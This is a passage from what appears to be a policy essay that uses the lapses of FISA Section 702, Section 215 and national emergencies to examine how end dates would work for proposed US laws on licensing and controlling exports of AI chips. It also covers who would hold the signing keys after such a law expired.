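(A stopgap law covered the first weeks of January 2018.)

Congress has generally made its changes to the law when renewing it, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The 2018 renewal required formal procedures for searching the data and put some limits on the FBI. In 2024 Congress required annual training, audits and senior approval for politically sensitive searches. It also banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, a drop of about 94%. The 2024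 law didn't cause all of that drop, because it partly codified approval rules the FBI already had.

But the same law broadened the power. It added international drug trafficking to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence and extended the duty to cooperate to many more businesses, including service providers that merely have access to communications equipment. A deadline gives everyone in the negotiation some leverage, including those who want more surveillance.

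In April 2026, Republican defections sank a five-year extension and an 18-month one, WYSU (2026) reported. The House settled for a ten-day extension, passed by voice vote shortly after 2 a.m., according to PBS's *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies* (2026). When those ten days ran out, Congress passed *S. 4465* (2026), whose main provision works "by striking April 30, 2026 and inserting June 12, 2026". Senators introduced the bill, both houses passed it and the president signed it on the same day. Ethereum's developers had similarly postponed their difficulty bomb by replacing one number with another.

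CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called the extension "a regular ritual for the Hill". Even so, Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of Section 702, used it to win a concession. He held up the six-week extension until the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to ask the government to publish a March ruling in which, he said, the surveillance court had found major compliance problems. Their letter asked for publication within 15 days. More than seven months later, the government still hadn't published the ruling.

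### The lapse of June 2026

In the weeks before 12 June, a three-year extension of Section 702 with moderate reforms looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had a reputation for using his post and his social media following to attack the president's opponents, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed — now what?* (2026). Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the surveillance power while he was in line to oversee it. Several attempts at an extension failed, both houses left Washington, and Section 702 expired for the first time.

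This is good evidence that the end date had some force. Under a permanent law, Pulte's opponents would have had to pass a repeal, which Trump could have vetoed. With a sunset clause, they only had to withhold their votes. They were also judging who would hold the power in 2026, which no legislator could have known when Congress set the end date in 2024.

But collection didn't stop, because when Congress created Section 702, it included a transition clause under which existing orders and directives "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration". The court had approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, so the agencies could keep collecting until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law lapsed. If the court had approved it the day before the lapse, they could have continued for almost a year.

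In AI chip terms, the authority to issue licences expired, but the licences already issued remained valid. This is like a signer preparing a stock of licences and then deleting the key, except that Congress could restore the authority by passing a law.

The companies are still bound too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the surveillance court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses, and that the law still protects companies that comply from lawsuits. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. A close precedent is Section 702's predecessor, the Protect America Act of 2007, a 180-day measure that expired in February 2008, five months before Congress passed a replacement. The court ruled that year that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry.

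People on both sides of the argument expected the lapse to have little immediate effect. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, who wants stronger privacy protections, thought the security risks were limited. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could avoid.

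The nine-month transition probably made it easier for Congress to let the law expire. Michigan Public reported that, by the government's account, intelligence from Section 702 underpins over 60% of the president's daily briefing. If that intelligence had stopped arriving at midnight on 12 June, members would have been under enormous pressure to pass another extension, just as Ethereum's users accepted every delay that kept their network running. Because the transition let the intelligence keep arriving, refusing an extension changed very little in practice.

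### Where Section 702 stood in December 2026

The Congressional Research Service expects that once the certification runs out, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies could hardly obtain hundreds of thousands of these orders a year, and many of their targets might not meet the standard.

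The government might also try to replace the power without Congress. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information. They wrote that, if necessary, the agencies should draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

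In November 2026 the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. The Democrats had just won both houses and would take control in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expected the new majority to reform the programme. But some senior Democrats wanted to renew it before January, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. They included Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House intelligence committee, and Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, who had refused to renew it in June.

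One plan was to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Congress had extended Section 702 this way in December 2023. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 others opposed the plan in a letter, published in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). Their objection was reasonable, because a member who objected to the surveillance would have had to vote against the whole defence bill. As of 18 November, the negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal.

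### Section 215, which stayed expired

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records and any other "tangible things" relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation. The FBI needed an order from the same surveillance court. The original end date was 31 December 2005, and Congress moved it nine times, sometimes by only a few weeks.

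In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress had renewed the power seven times by then. Some members knew about the programme from classified briefings but couldn't discuss it in public, so the open debate Hamilton had in mind was impossible. A chip authority would have the same problem if legislators had to renew it without knowing whom it had refused and why.

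The next deadline, on 1 June 2015, came much closer to working as supporters of sunsets hope. By then the public knew about the programme, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May that Section 215 didn't authorise it. Congress let the power lapse for about a day, then passed a law that ended the bulk collection and extended the rest of Section 215 to December 2019.

After one more short extension, the power expired on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never agreed on a final text. The agencies also had less reason to fight for renewal. The National Security Agency had already closed its phone-records programme in 2019, which had technical problems and produced little useful intelligence, and the FBI could still use subpoenas and an older, narrower law on business records.

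Even after this lapse, the FBI could use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before 15 March 2020 and for suspected offences that took place before that date. Section 702's transition ends in March 2027, but this exception has no end date, and counterterrorism investigations can stay open for years.

### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

Congress has to act to renew Section 702, but under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 the president can renew a national emergency without Congress. Declaring an emergency gives the president access to special powers in more than a hundred other laws. The emergency ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.

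A national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. That is a much shorter limit than the five or six years Congress used to give Section 702, yet about 50 emergencies were in force in 2026. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency, 46 times by the end of 2025, mainly to keep a legal basis for sanctions.

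Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The original Act let the two houses end one without the president, but the Supreme Court ruled out that kind of procedure in 1983. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed the resolution. The House vote to override him was 248 to 181, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, with a resolution that President Biden signed.

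The president can continue an emergency with one signature, but Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end one that the president wants to keep. A sunset clause normally has the opposite effect. A renewal notice in an official journal is also very little evidence that anyone has reconsidered the emergency. Among working systems, the closest parallel is Lido's current emergency committee, which extends its own authority each year by sending a heartbeat.

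The Act's one-off deadline worked better. When Congress passed the Act, four old emergencies were still in force, including one that President Roosevelt had declared in 1933. After two years, the Act ended most of the powers that depended on those emergencies, and presidents could not renew them. Congress exempted a few laws that it expected the government to keep needing.

Emergency powers have also kept US export controls in force after their statute expired. The Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001. Three days earlier, President George W. Bush had declared a national emergency and ordered the export rules to continue under a different law. Presidents renewed that emergency every year, so the rules stayed in force for 17 years until Congress passed a replacement with no end date in 2018. The Commerce Department now uses that law to decide which AI chips companies may sell abroad.

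### Three bills on chips and AI

As of 5 December 2026, Congress was close to adding new chip controls to the defence bill. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Jim Banks, the Senate sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act, had got it into the Senate's version. China objected to the plan to include three export-control measures, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed, and the final text was due within days.

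The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia, AMD and other companies from selling AI chips as powerful as Nvidia's advanced Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. If the ban took effect in December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028.

The words "at least" make the 18 months a minimum, whereas a sunset clause sets a maximum. The ban would eventually end, but the Commerce Department's power to control chip exports is permanent, so a company would still need an export licence to sell these chips to China. The department could refuse one indefinitely without a vote in Congress. It already decides case by case on the H200, which is a generation behind Blackwell (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress could extend the ban itself by passing another law.

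The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the secretary of commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the buyer's data centre would count. Rehman criticises the inspection option because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips out first.

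The bill requires a way to detect diverted chips, but not a kill switch or any other way to disable them. It also limits the secretary to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which would make it hard to require Petrie's embedded off-switch or a flexHEG, since nobody has built either. A licence check in firmware might be feasible sooner, and could perhaps qualify if it also reported the chip's location, but a simpler location check would satisfy the requirement.

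This provision sets a deadline for the requirement to start but no end date. The power to demand inspections and location checks would continue until Congress repealed it, even though each check would be brief. The secretary could presumably relax the rules before then, but a sunset clause would force Congress to decide whether to renew the power.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to throttle or shut down the most powerful AI models, but it wouldn't put anything in the chips. An end date on each order would give a company some protection against a shutdown that everyone had forgotten to lift. The department could issue a new order the next day, though, so only an end date on its power to issue orders would make Congress reconsider that power.

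Attaching the chip measures to the defence bill makes them likely to pass, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. It also gives members little chance to vote on them separately, which is what the privacy groups complained about with Section 702. If Congress later put an end date on a chip authority and renewed it through the defence bill, the renewal could become as routine as the bill itself.

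### When the law lapses but the keys still work

None of these bills would create a signing key that a chip needs in order to run. If a later law created one and then lapsed, the chips would keep checking signatures.

When Section 702's transition period ends, phone and internet companies will be able to refuse orders to hand over messages, because those orders will no longer have legal force, and their networks will keep running as before. A licensed chip can't check whether a law is still in force, and if it was built to stop when its license expires, it will stop unless somebody signs a new one.

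Congress could copy Section 702's transition clause and let existing licences run to their own end dates, but the chips would stop working when those licences expired. A transition period gives the government time to adjust to losing a surveillance power, but it would only give chip owners more time to lobby for renewal.

US agencies need legal authority and funding to act, so after the lapse the agency might have no power to run the signing service, even for long enough to release the chips. An owner could ask a court to order the agency to sign, but the agency could reply that Congress had taken away its power to do so.

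To avoid this, the law would have to tell the agency what to do with the keys before the end date. The instruction would depend on the chip:

- If the licence check is in firmware, the agency and the chip maker could sign an update that removes it. Owners would have to install the update before their last licences ran out.
- If the check is in the circuits, as in Petrie's main design, the agency could publish the private key, so that owners could sign their own licences.
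- If the chips accept a common weekly notice, like Buterin's, the signers could publish notices for every week of the hardware's remaining life.

The duty would have to carry a penalty. The letter Wyden obtained in April contained only a request to make a secret ruling public within 15 days. An agency that didn't want to give up its keys could find reasons for delay at least as easily, and each week of delay would make owners more willing to accept a renewal.

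An official who ignored the lapse would be harder to stop. The chips would still accept the agency's signatures, so the agency could keep granting licences and attaching conditions to them. A court could declare this illegal, but only if somebody sued, and an owner who was still getting licences would have little reason to. An owner who was not getting them might win in court and still not have a working chip. Under Section 702, by contrast, companies that receive orders can challenge them before complying.

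Foreign owners would be in an even weaker position, because they can't vote for the legislators who decide on renewal and American courts may not help them much. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that the warrant reformers want would protect Americans, but agencies could still search foreigners' messages without one. If Congress reformed a chip authority at renewal, it might similarly add an appeal process for American data centres without extending it to anyone else.

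A company might also hold the keys. A sunset clause could then end the legal duty to check licences, but the chip maker could keep checking them for its own reasons, such as charging customers for extra functions. While Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act, NVIDIA announced that it would require location checks for some foreign cloud providers. If the Act passed and later lapsed, NVIDIA could keep the checks as a condition of sale.

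Working keys would also make the power easier to restore. In 2001 the president needed only an emergency declaration to keep the export rules in force, because the officials, forms and regulations were still in place. A future president might try the same with a lapsed chip-licensing law. Courts might reject the attempt, especially for chips that Americans own and use at home. But during the case, the government would still have the keys, and the chips would still need its signatures to run.
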